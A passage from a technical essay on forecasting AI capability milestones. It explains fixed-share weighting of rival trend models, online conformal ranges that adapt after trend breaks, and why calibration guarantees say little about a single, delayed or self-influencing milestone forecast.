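van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, named this the catch-up phenomenon and demonstrated it on the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicted each character from the one before it and another from the two before it, with both learning as they went. The simpler model was better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits, or about 28,000 nats. The more complex model was better from then on, but ordinary weighting began to follow it only at around 310,000 characters, when it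 had made up the whole deficit. For the 210,000 characters in between, the combination behaved like the worse model.

AI forecasters are likely to have the same problem, because a model that predicted the slow years well can have much more weight than its rivals when progress speeds up. The remedy is to limit how low any model's weight can fall.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, adapted the weighting method to compete with the best sequence of models. In their fixed-share method, the forecaster updates the weights as before, and then every model hands over a fixed fraction *α* of its weight, split equally among the others:

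new weight = (1 − *α*) × *w* + *α* × (1 − *w*) ÷ (*N* − 1)

Here *w* is the model's weight after the usual update. With *α* at 5%, the weights after the first yes in the example change from 11.8%, 35.3%, 5.9% and 47.1% to 12.6%, 34.6%, 7.2% and 45.6%. The difference is small in one round, but it stops any model from falling below 1.7%. In the example with a break after ten quarters, it has a large effect:

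| Yes answers since the break | Next forecast, ordinary weighting | Next forecast, fixed share at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 16% |
| 1 | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 16% | 49% |
| 3 | 18% | 64% |
| 4 | 21% | 70% |
| 6 | 36% | 73% |
| 8 | 55% | 74% |

Fixed share costs an extra 0.3 nats during the ten quiet quarters and saves 6.7 nats in the eight that follow.

The minimum weight also limits the damage from any one round. *Soft-Bayes* (2019), a paper on combining forecasts under log loss, warns that a single round of poor prediction can be very damaging. With four models and 5% sharing, the combination's loss in any one round is at most 4.1 nats above the best model's, because that model always has at least 1.7% of the weight. Fixed share also restores some weight, before the next round, to a model that gave 0% to something that happened. Under ordinary weighting, that model's weight would stay at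 zero however well it did later.

The bound for fixed share comes from the same argument as the ln *N* bound. The method is equivalent to a weighted average over every possible sequence of models, including sequences that switch many times. A sequence starts with a weight of 1/*N* for its first model, multiplied by *α*/(*N* − 1) for each switch and by 1 − *α* for each round in which it could have switched but didn't. The combination trails any sequence by at most minus the logarithm of that starting weight. For a sequence with *k* switches in *T* rounds, and with *α* tuned to *k*/(*T* − 1), this is

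ln *N* + *k* ln(*N* − 1) + (*T* − 1) × *H*(*k*/(*T* − 1))

where *H*(*a*) = −*a* ln *a* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*) is the entropy in nats. The first term is the price of not knowing which model is best at the start, the second of not knowing which one comes next at each switch, and the third of not knowing when the switches happen.

With four models, two switches and 40 rounds (ten years of quarterly forecasts), the terms are 1.4, 2.2 and 7.9, or about 11.5 nats in total and 0.29 per round. Most of the total comes from not knowing when the trend will break. If the best sequence gave the outcomes a typical probability of 80%, a gap of 0.29 nats means the combination gave them at least about 60%. If the best sequence managed less than about 67%, the bound can't rule out that the combination did worse than someone who said 50% every time.

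A forecaster may care more about the latest stretch of rounds than about the whole record. In *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) calculated exactly how far fixed share can fall behind the best model over any unbroken stretch. With four models and 5% sharing, it falls at most 4.6 nats behind over a ten-round stretch that begins after the first round, whatever happened earlier. They also proved that for any other method, some version of fixed share has a worst-case record on such stretches that is at least as good. A forecaster whose only concern is switching between the models in the pool therefore has little reason to look for a cleverer method.

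### How fast to share weight

The tuned rate depends on the number of switches, which nobody knows in advance. The bound for other rates shows how much a bad guess costs. These figures are for four models and 40 rounds, in nats:

| Sharing rate | No switches | Two switches | Six switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 13.2 | 35.9 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 11.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 15.1 | 25.0 |

For zero to two switches, a rate of a few per cent is always close to the best choice. Forecasting 50% every time loses 27.7 nats over 40 rounds. With six switches (the last column), the bound guarantees almost no improvement on that, even when the best sequence of models is perfect. Fixed share can follow a process that changes occasionally, but 40 rounds are too few to guarantee much about one that changes every year or two.

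The forecaster can also learn the rate from the data. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) analyses a method that does this as it goes. Over *T* rounds, its total log loss is at most ln 2 + ½ ln *T* higher than that of fixed share with the best fixed rate, or at most 2.5 nats higher over 40 rounds. *Tracking climate models* (Monteleoni, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) uses an algorithm that learns the rate in a similar way to track which of 20 climate models was predicting best over more than a century of temperature data. AI forecasters have far fewer rounds to learn from than climate scientists do, so for a short record it is simpler to fix the rate at about 5%.

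Koolen and de Rooij also describe lowering the switching rate over time, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of rounds so far. The forecaster then doesn't have to guess the number of switches, but the method does best when most switches come early. This suits statistical models that need time to learn, as in the *Dorian Gray* example. It suits AI progress less well, because AI that speeds up AI research could cause a break at any point, including late in the record.

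Sharing weight equally among all the models also ignores how they are related. If the pool contains doubling times of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months, a change from 7 to 6 seems more likely than one from 7 to 3. Koolen and de Rooij therefore order the models and pass more weight to close neighbours, but this makes the method slower to respond to a sudden large change in pace. A forecaster concerned about both small and large changes can pass half of the shared weight to neighbours and spread the rest over the whole pool.

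### Which models to admit

A larger pool is more likely to contain a good model, and it raises the bound on extra loss only modestly. Doubling the pool from four models to eight raises the bound for two switches in 40 rounds from 11.5 to 13.9 nats. Epoch AI fitted its eight curves to four versions of each dataset. Treating every combination as a model would make 32 and raise the bound to 18.2 nats, or 0.46 per round. That is a lot of extra loss to risk for models that mostly agree with one another.

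The forecaster can include curves chosen with hindsight, as long as each one gives its probability before the outcome is known. Such a curve may fit past data misleadingly well, but once included it gains weight only by predicting well. The forecaster can also include a model refitted each quarter to the last year of data, a prediction market or a colleague's judgement, because the proof doesn't depend on how an expert arrives at its probability.

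Near-duplicate models distort the starting weights. Suppose the forecaster adds two variants of the four-month trend that give the same 0.6. With equal weights for all six models, the first combined forecast rises from 0.425 to 0.483, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The forecaster can avoid this by splitting the trend's original weight equally among its three versions, giving each 1/12 and leaving the other models at 1/4 each. Chernov and colleagues' version of the bound covers this case because it replaces ln *N* with the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the model's starting weight. The bound is 2.5 nats for any one version, but if the three always agree, they count as a single model with a weight of 1/4 and a bound of 1.4 nats. With fixed share, the forecaster should return weight in proportion to the starting weights, since equal shares would gradually bring the distortion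 back.

Some models can't forecast every question. A curve fitted to METR's time horizons, for example, can't forecast a maths benchmark. Freund and colleagues allow such models to skip questions. The forecaster averages only the models that give a forecast, rescales their weights after the outcome so that their total stays the same, and leaves the other models' weights unchanged. Suppose the faster-than-exponential model, with 47.1% of the weight after the first yes, skips the next question, and the other three again give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The combined forecast is then 0.456. The result is the same as if the absent model had also given 0.456.

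This version guarantees that the combination trails each model by at most ln *N*, counting only the questions that model answered. This keeps specialised models useful. But a model's weight can be large because it did well on a few questions long ago, so the forecaster should check how many rounds each weight is based on.

### Comparison with expert panels

Organisations that survey experts about AI usually report the median answer. For the four models in the example, the median is 0.4, close to the weighted average of 0.425. The two can diverge over time because the median does not depend on past accuracy. Suppose three of five experts say 10% every quarter, the other two say 90%, and the event happens every time. After 40 quarters, the median's total log loss is 92 nats, while the weighted combination's is at most 5.8.

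*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that disagreement between experts makes up roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty. A median reduces the disagreement to one number, whereas an average of the experts' full distributions keeps it. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. If this happens, the weighting method raises the weight of a panellist who said 90% by half relative to one who said 60%, while a median still counts both equally.

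Still, medians are sensible when there are few outcomes to learn from. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in the subject and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. It finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so giving one group more weight would have gained little. Weighting individuals by their record wasn't possible during the tournament, because everyone had finished forecasting before the answers came in. That method needs outcomes to arrive between forecasts, which doesn't happen with distant milestones.

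People can also react to news before any question has an answer. FutureSearch, a company that co-wrote the AI 2027 timelines forecast, describes how two of the forecast's co-authors changed their dates for an AI system that can do the work of the best programmers. By January 2026, their medians had moved later, to late 2029 and early 2032, partly because progress had been slower than they expected. In April, they moved their dates earlier, after METR's doubling time had fallen to about four months. Fixed share can reverse in the same way, using a rule that anyone can check. But it updates only on scored outcomes, so it would not respond to a new training method or a cut in spending until the effects appeared in the readings.

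The forecaster can add a panel's median forecast to the four curves as a fifth expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a suitable survey, in which panellists forecast near-term progress in METR's time horizons. Adding the median raises the ln *N* bound by only 0.22 nats, and later readings will show how much weight the panel deserves.

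### When every model is wrong

All of these guarantees compare the combination only with the models in the pool. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in it, so the combination in the example must stay between 10% and 80%. If every model gives a result a 2% chance and it happens, the combination loses 3.9 nats whatever the weights are. Its regret in that round is still zero, because no model in the pool did better.

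Shared errors are a serious problem for forecasts of AI milestones because the rival curves rely on much of the same evidence. If METR's horizons overstate what AI systems can do in real projects, all four models will forecast milestones in those projects too early, and moving weight between the models can't correct the error. A new set of tasks that lowers every reading would have a similar effect. The differences between the curves give some idea of how fast the readings might rise, but very little idea of the errors they share.

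The forecaster can limit losses by including a model that assigns 50% to every question. With five models and ordinary weighting, the total loss over 40 rounds is then at most 29.3 nats, or 0.73 per round, even if the other four fail completely. When the possible outcomes are ranges of readings, a catch-all model for surprises can help in a similar way. The forecaster can also use the combined forecast as a feature in defensive forecasting, which corrects a bias the models share if it lasts long enough. These safeguards prevent very poor scores, but they cannot predict when an AI system will finish a month-long project if no model in the pool has useful information about it.

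## Setting ranges for the next result when errors drift

If every model in the pool shares an error, the combined forecast can be too low for several releases in a row. The forecaster can allow for this by publishing a range around the forecast and basing its width on past errors. The standard method is conformal prediction, which sets the width to reach a target coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges.

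### Ranges from past errors

Errors are convenient to measure in doublings. If the forecast is 40 hours, a reading of either 20 or 80 hours means an error of one doubling. Suppose a forecaster's last nine forecasts were off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 doublings. For a range with 80% coverage, the forecaster adds one to the number of past errors and takes 80% of the result, which gives 8. The eighth smallest error is 1.0, so the range is one doubling either side of the forecast, or 20 to 80 hours. These are errors in predicting METR's published readings, so they include measurement noise as well as mistakes about the trend.

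*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains why this works. If the new error and the nine old ones are exchangeable (every order of the ten is equally likely), the new error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will be wider.

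After a trend break, the errors are no longer exchangeable. If the doubling time falls from 196 days to 110 and the forecaster keeps the old line, the line falls behind by one doubling about every eight months. After eight months, a system exactly on the new trend is at the upper edge of the range, so about half of readings miss instead of one in five, and the share keeps rising. *OmniST* (2026) reports the same problem in forecasting sensor readings, where a width fixed on earlier errors is systematically too small for later ones. Its method recalculates the width from recent errors and then corrects it for recent misses, which restores coverage but widens the ranges.

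### Correcting the width after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès introduced an online version that needs no assumption about the errors. Their method adjusts the miss rate used to look up a width in the record of past errors. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, applied the same correction directly to the half-width, the distance from the forecast to either end of the range:

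new half-width = old half-width + *η* × (miss − *α*)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if not, *α* is the permitted miss rate, and *η* is the step size. With *α* = 0.2 and *η* = 0.5, a miss adds 0.4 doublings to the half-width and a hit subtracts 0.1. One miss and four hits, a miss rate of 20%, therefore leave the half-width unchanged. Like the defensive forecasts described earlier, this method corrects for a running total of past errors.

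Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, give a bound that covers this update. Suppose every error is between 0 and *B*. A half-width above *B* can't miss, so the next update reduces it. A negative half-width means an empty range, which always misses, so the next update increases it. Since one update adds at most *η*(1 − *α*) and removes at most *ηα*, the half-width always stays between −*ηα* and *B* + *η*(1 − *α*). Adding up the updates over *T* rounds gives

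final half-width − starting half-width = *η* × (number of misses − *αT*)

If the starting half-width is between 0 and *B*, the left side can't be larger than *B* + *η* in either direction. Dividing by *ηT* gives the bound:

|miss rate − *α*| ≤ (*B* + *η*) ÷ (*ηT*)

This holds for any sequence of errors up to *B*. If *B* is 4 doublings, no forecast is off by more than a factor of 16, and the bound is 9/*T*. After 20 releases the bound is 0.45, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 65%, a range too wide to be informative. After 200 releases, which would take 30 years at the 2025 pace of new records, the bound is 0.045 and the miss rate must be between 15.5% and 24.5%.

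A forecaster can set a much lower limit on misses by starting with a very wide range. If the half-width starts at 4 doublings, the same equation allows at most four misses in the first 20 releases. But the first range around a 40-hour forecast would then run from 2.5 to 640 hours, and narrowing it to one doubling on either side would take 30 hits in a row.

### Seven releases with a sudden rise

This invented example starts from the half-width of 1.0 calculated above. The fourth release is far above the forecast, and the forecasting model catches up only gradually.

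| Release | Half-width | Error | Result | Next half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Hit | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Hit | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Hit | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | Miss | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | Miss | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Hit | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Hit | 1.3 |

The range widens only after the miss. Three quiet releases had narrowed it, so it was at its narrowest when the rise came. If the forecast for the fourth release was 40 hours, the range ran from 25 to 65 hours and the reading was 149 hours. Even so, the online ranges miss twice, while a fixed half-width of 1.0 would have missed all four of the last releases.

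If a single update adjusts both ends of the range, a result above the range also lowers the bottom end, even though no result fell below it. The forecaster can avoid this by updating each end separately, allowing 10% of results to fall above the range and 10% below. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani did this when they forecast COVID-19 deaths.

When errors drift, the forecaster has to refit the model as well as widen the range. If the forecaster keeps the old 196-day line after the pace changes to 110 days, the error grows by about 0.22 doublings per release. The half-width can grow that fast only if the ranges miss often enough, and the long-run miss rate is *α* plus the growth per release divided by *η*, or 64%. The bound doesn't rule this out, because *B* grows with the errors.

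### Choosing the step size

A larger step restores coverage faster after a break but makes the ranges less stable. With a step of 2, the half-widths for the first three releases in the example are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. The fourth is −0.2, so the range is empty when the sudden rise comes. After two misses, the half-width is 3.0, or a factor of eight in either direction.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani usually set the step to a tenth of the largest recent error. In the example, that is 0.12 before the rise and 0.19 after it. With these steps, the half-width changes smoothly, from 0.93 at the fourth release to 1.38 at the seventh, but three results fall outside their ranges instead of two.

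No constant step is ideal for stable data either. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates proved that even when errors come from a stable distribution, a constant step keeps producing some ranges that are certain to miss and others that are certain to hit, however long the forecaster continues. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the width settles at the right value, but the worst-case guarantee weakens because small steps correct misses slowly. For example, if the step is 0.5 divided by the number of rounds raised to the power 0.6, the bound is still above 1 after 200 releases, so it rules out nothing. The forecaster can also return to a larger step after a suspected break. The bound still shrinks towards zero if such resets are rare and the steps don't shrink too fast in between.

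Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out when a worst-case guarantee harms forecasts of stable data. Even a perfect 80% range won't miss exactly 20% of the time, and over *T* releases the number of misses typically deviates from the target by √(0.16*T*) through chance alone. A guarantee that keeps the count closer to the target than this requires the forecaster to change ranges that were already right. Gui and colleagues proved that a guarantee need not worsen forecasts by more than a constant factor if the permitted gap in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*. The constant-step bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/*T*. But in the example it permits a deviation of nine misses, which chance typically produces only after about 500 releases. AI forecasters will therefore rarely encounter this problem and have more reason to worry about responding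 too slowly.

Other methods spare the forecaster from choosing a single step. Gibbs and Candès later developed DtACI, which runs several copies of their update with different steps and gives more weight to those that have recently done well, much like the weighting of rival growth models. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several differently tuned versions because those that adjust strongly recover quickly after a break but then oscillate, while those that adjust weakly may keep missing too often for a long time.

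*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) removes the step size. Its method treats the problem as investing in two imaginary stocks, one that gains value after a miss and one that gains after a hit. The half-width depends on the investor's wealth and on how much the miss rate to date exceeds the target. It can therefore grow by multiplication, which suits errors whose scale keeps rising. On the seven releases above, however, the half-widths would be 1.9, 0.2, 1.5, 0.5, 1.7, 0.8 and 2.2. They swing because the method estimates the miss rate from a handful of outcomes, and the swings shrink only as the record grows.

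### Coverage over short windows

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), a paper on robot control, points out that the argument behind the bound also works for any run of consecutive rounds. Over *W* such rounds, the miss rate is at most *α* + (*B* + *η*)/(*ηW*). In the example, this limit is again 65% for 20 releases, and it is above 100% for five. Starting from the half-width of 0.7 just before the rise, the method could miss nine times in a row, which would take 16 months at the 2025 pace, but only if the errors approached the maximum of 4 doublings. If the errors stayed at 2 doublings, the ranges would miss four times.

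In practice, the online update usually does much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of stock prices, using 90% ranges and measuring coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With their step size, the bound allows the miss rate over the first 500 days to be up to 36 percentage points off target. The actual coverage always stayed at least as close to 90% as it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Ranges without the online correction failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès tested 12 stocks and chose to show four on which the uncorrected method clearly failed, but the online version did well on all 12.

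The COVID-19 forecasts are closer to the AI problem because they covered a sudden surge. In the winter of 2020–21, the combined forecast that US health officials used for deaths in California had 80% ranges that missed in eight of ten weeks. A version corrected by Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani missed in three. Besides adjusting the ranges after misses, their method used a second model, which learned from forecasting errors in all 50 states, to predict how large the next error in California would be. An AI forecaster could try the same with other benchmarks, widening the range for METR's next reading if forecasts for several of them have just turned out too low. This would help only if the benchmarks tend to jump together and results for the others come out first.

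Recent research has tried to make coverage recover faster after a break. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method whose coverage stayed close to a 90% target after simulated breaks, while the comparison methods adapted poorly. But the "local" coverage in these tests is an average over 250 rounds. At the 2025 pace, METR's list would take almost 38 years to add 250 records.

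Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, sets a stricter target by limiting the average chance of a miss, given what the forecaster knew each time, instead of the share of ranges that missed, which depends partly on luck. If the process may change without warning, no finite range can guarantee a limit on the chance of a miss in a single round, but a method can guarantee a limit on the average. Fang's method adds an allowance for luck to the number of misses so far. If another miss might push this total above the limit, the forecaster gives a range that includes every possible value.

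In simulations with two breaks and a 5% target, the average miss chance of ordinary conformal ranges rose to about 8%. The original online method went above 5% at some point in almost all of the 500 runs, and Fang's method never did. But by Fang's formulas, a forecaster who permits 20% misses and wants 95% confidence in the guarantee can't give a finite range for any of the first 20 releases, which would take three years at the 2025 pace. Guarantees for the most recent rounds are even harder to obtain. With a window of fixed length, the allowance for luck eventually becomes larger than the window, so Fang recommends windows that lengthen over time. None of these theorems gives an AI forecaster a useful way to tell whether the last five ranges were reliable.

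### Useless ranges with perfect coverage

A forecaster can achieve exactly 80% coverage without knowing anything about AI by giving a range that includes every possible reading in four rounds out of five and an empty range in the fifth. Perdomo and Recht describe a similar trick for predicting a quantile, the value that a given share of outcomes should fall below. The forecaster predicts the highest possible value whenever the share so far is at or below the target, and the lowest whenever it is above. This method reaches the target share in the long run without using any outcomes.

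Some serious methods partly rely on the same effect. Liu and colleagues tested several on ten years of American Express share prices, with a target of 95% coverage. DtACI had the best coverage figure, at 95.6% of days, but its ranges were infinite on at least one day in ten. Their own method covered 93.2% with an average width of 14.8, and never missed more than four days in a row. An older method, which like theirs has no step size, covered 92.0% with an average width of 16.9, and once missed 15 days in a row.

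To detect useless ranges, the forecaster scores the width as well as the misses. The pinball loss, which Liu and colleagues use to build their method, does both. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, it charges 0.2 for every doubling by which the half-width exceeds the error, and 0.8 for every doubling by which it falls short. If the errors come from a stable distribution, the half-width with the lowest expected loss is the one that covers 80% of them. These are the results for the seven releases:

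| Method | Misses | Half-widths | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed half-width | 4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Step of 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| A tenth of the largest recent error | 3 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Step of 2 | 2 | Empty to 3.0 | 0.37 |
| No step size (Liu and colleagues) | 3 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.38 |

Steps of 0.5 and 2 produce the same number of misses, but the loss is about 50% higher with a step of 2. Alternating between a half-width of 4 and an empty range would give a loss of about 0.64 per release on errors of this average size. Seven releases are too few to identify the best of the serious methods, but they are enough to detect a trick like this alternation.

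Liu and colleagues also recommend running each method at many target levels and plotting the average width of its ranges against the coverage it achieved. One method is clearly better than another if its ranges are narrower at every level of coverage. The average is more revealing than the median because a few very wide ranges barely affect the median.

No method can avoid the trade-off between coverage and width on every sequence. Srinivas (2025) shows why in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, with an example adapted here to AI readings. Suppose a forecaster may miss half of 200 readings, and the first 100 errors are spread between 0 and 0.1 doublings. The remaining errors then either grow tenfold or shrink to a tenth. In hindsight, a half-width of 0.1 would have been enough if they grew, and 0.01 if they shrank. During the first 100 readings, the forecaster can't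 tell which will happen. A forecaster who covers many of those readings will have used ranges far too wide if the errors then shrink, and one who waits for the later readings will need much wider ranges if the errors grow.

Srinivas proved that a method can keep its ranges within a fixed multiple of the best width in hindsight only if it misses several times as often as permitted. The number of extra misses grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest widths that might be needed. Such a method must also miss more often on stable data than one designed only for stable data. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether overly wide ranges or extra misses matter more. If a capability arriving unexpectedly early would hurt a planner most, it makes sense to keep the upper end of the range high through quiet periods, even though the pinball loss will be worse in most quarters.

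## Checking how far the guarantees reach for a single milestone

The guarantees for calibrated forecasts, weighted models and online ranges all describe long series of forecasts. A planner may need only one forecast, such as the 50% chance of a 160-hour reading by 30 June 2027. Before using a guarantee to support that number, the forecaster can go through a short checklist:

1. How many rounds will there be?
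2. Is the claim about the whole series or about one event?
3. Does the milestone stay reached once it has happened?
4. How long does each answer take to arrive?
5. Can the forecast change the outcome?

Few rounds, single events, permanent milestones and slow answers all weaken what a guarantee can support. Forecasts that influence outcomes do not break it.

### Counting the rounds

The basic defensive method keeps the average forecast within 1/√*T* of the average outcome after *T* rounds. The bound is 0.29 after 12 rounds and 0.10 after 100. If a forecaster's probabilities average 50% over 12 quarters, the events could happen anywhere from 21% to 79% of the time. A forecaster who wants a bound of 0.05 needs 400 rounds (1 ÷ 0.05²), which would take 100 years at one forecast per quarter.

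Asking many questions at once doesn't improve the worst-case bound. Suppose the forecaster asks about ten benchmarks on the same day each quarter. All ten answers could turn out alike, and none arrives in time to correct the other nine forecasts. In that case, ten questions provide no more evidence than one, so after three years the bound is still 0.29. Real benchmarks don't move in perfect step, so 40 answers a year probably contain more evidence than four, but a worst-case bound can't be based on that assumption.

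### One event

With a single event, *T* is 1 and the bound is 1, which every forecast satisfies. The forecaster can still choose the probability with the smallest worst-case loss. Under squared error, the worst case is 0.81 for a forecast of 90%, 0.49 for 70% and 0.25 for 50%. Every other forecast has a worst case above 0.25, so 50% is the best choice by this criterion. It is also the best choice under log loss, with a worst case of 0.69 nats.

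In the ladder of thresholds, the trend forecaster gave 65% to an 80-hour reading by the end of March, 50% to 160 hours by the end of June, and 1% to 320 hours. Someone guarding against the worst case on each question separately would give all three 50%, a forecast that contains no information about AI.

The safe number also depends on which ranges the question uses. Suppose a forecaster has to divide 100% among four ranges: below 80 hours, 80 to 160, 160 to 320, and above 320. The safest division under squared error is 25% each, which puts the chance of reaching 160 hours at 50%. Merging the top two ranges changes the safest division to a third each and lowers the chance of reaching 160 hours to 33%.

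One outcome can't show that a forecast was calibrated either. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls forecasts calibrated on a set of events if their probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. With a single event, that number is 0 or 1, so only a forecast close to 0% or 100% can come close to matching it.

### Milestones that stay reached

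Most capability milestones, once reached, stay reached. Suppose someone asks every month for 36 months whether an AI system will have finished a month-long software project by the end of that month, and the first success comes in month 30. A forecaster who repeats the last outcome forecasts 0% for the first 30 months and 100% for the last six. The forecasts add up to 6 and the outcomes to 7, so the average error is 1/36, or 0.028. The rule meets its guarantee but gives no warning, since the forecast is still 0% for the month in which the milestone is reached.

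Another forecaster says 5% for 24 months, 40% for the next six, and 100% once the project is done. Most planners would much prefer these forecasts, but the rule scores better, with 0.028 for both average error and Brier score, against the forecaster's 0.072 and 0.034. If the questions continued for another five years, both records would improve without any further skill, because each month adds a correct forecast of 100%. Only log loss clearly shows the rule's failure, because the rule gave 0% to something that happened.

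Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a similar problem with rare events, where predicting no change does well until the event happens. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who says 0% has a slightly better record than one who says 2% for as long as nothing happens. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the total squared error is 1.00 for the first forecaster and 0.98 for the second, so the better forecaster is ahead by only 0.02 after 50 years.

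The forecaster can ask each month whether the milestone will arrive within the next two years, so that early warnings count. But a "no" takes two years to confirm.

### Answers that arrive late

A defensive forecaster corrects past errors, which is impossible before the answers arrive. If every question takes 24 months to settle, the forecaster has to publish 24 monthly forecasts before learning the first answer.

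*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends a solution that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. The forecaster runs several copies of the method, and each copy makes a new forecast only after it has the answer to its previous one. If questions are monthly and each answer arrives just before the forecast 24 months later, this takes 24 copies. The first copy forecasts in months 1, 25, 49, 73 and 97, and each later copy starts one month after the one before it. Over ten years there are 120 questions, so each copy gets only five rounds. The bound is therefore 1/√5, or 0.45, for each copy and for all the forecasts together. With immediate answers it would be 0.09. To reach 0.10 despite the delay, each copy would need 100 rounds, which would take 200 years.

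No method can avoid this penalty on every sequence. If the outcomes change only once every 24 months, all the questions in a block have the same answer, and ten years contain only five separate outcomes. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies the regret bound for arbitrary sequences, but for outcomes from a stable distribution it only adds an amount that depends on how many answers are outstanding. That amount matters less as the record grows.

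The forecaster can reduce the regret that comes from delay by mixing slow questions with fast ones. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits regret into a part from learning and a part from delay. The delay part grows with the square root of the total delay across all the questions. If only 20 of the 120 questions take 24 months and the rest settle at once, the total delay falls to a sixth and the delay part to about 41%. This improves the average over all the questions, but the forecasts for the slow ones could still be poor.

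The delay may also keep growing, as it does when forecasters ask about ever more distant milestones. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this case in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, using a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times and the third a hundred times, always before seeing how that coin landed. The best forecast is 50% every time, which gives a total squared error of 27.75 over the 111 predictions for the first three coins.

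A gambler who always says 100% heads has a worse expected score than the best forecaster. But if the third coin lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most 11, however the first two coins landed. The best forecaster's loss is then at least 16.75 higher, a gap of at least 15% of the largest possible loss. Each later coin gives the gambler another chance to take the lead, because it counts for more than all the earlier coins combined. If we add a second gambler who always says tails, no method can make its average regret shrink to zero.

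Many AI forecasts depend on one another in much the same way. If a hundred questions about 2035 all depend on whether AI systems do most AI research by then, the boldest forecaster on the winning side will look brilliant, even if they were just lucky about that one outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm, EvOp, that compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each was made after the previous question was resolved. By this standard, the 120 monthly questions count as five. If one of the forecasters gives the true probabilities on some series of questions, EvOp's forecasts on that series eventually become just as good. However, the researchers could prove only "very, very weak" limits on how long this takes.

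### Forecasts that change the outcome

People have long worried that public forecasts defeat themselves. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be calibrated, but they did not show how to find one efficiently.

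Defensive forecasting's bound covers outcomes that someone chooses after seeing the forecast. In the earlier example, a government's suspensions of training made the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50%, and only then. A forecaster who repeats the last outcome says 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and so on, while the outcomes are yes, no, yes, no. After 12 rounds, the forecasts and the outcomes both average exactly 50%, so the guarantee holds even though every forecast was completely wrong.

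Perdomo proved that a forecaster can also turn such a method into a single randomised rule for new cases. The rule's expected errors are small by every measure the forecaster chose to control, even if people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. But the result requires the cases to come from a fixed population and to react to forecasts in a fixed way. It would be much better suited to a hospital predicting heart disease in thousands of patients than to a forecaster with one AI milestone.

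Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be of little use when they affect outcomes. Suppose investors fund a project in proportion to its forecast chance of success, so that the true chance always equals the forecast. Forecasts of 50%, 90% and 100% would then all be perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier scores would be 0.25, 0.09 and a perfect 0. The 50% forecasts would explain none of the variation in the outcomes, yet someone who looked only at the outcomes that followed them would find no better forecast. Perdomo proved in general that forecasts can pass every calibration test of this kind and still have the worst possible accuracy.

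When forecasters can influence events, rewarding accuracy encourages them to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. For a dangerous capability, a planner may instead want a warning that prevents the event, even though this makes the forecast look wrong. Sempere considers asking for the probability of the event if nobody takes countermeasures, but if people do take them, nobody can settle the question.

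### What extra assumptions buy

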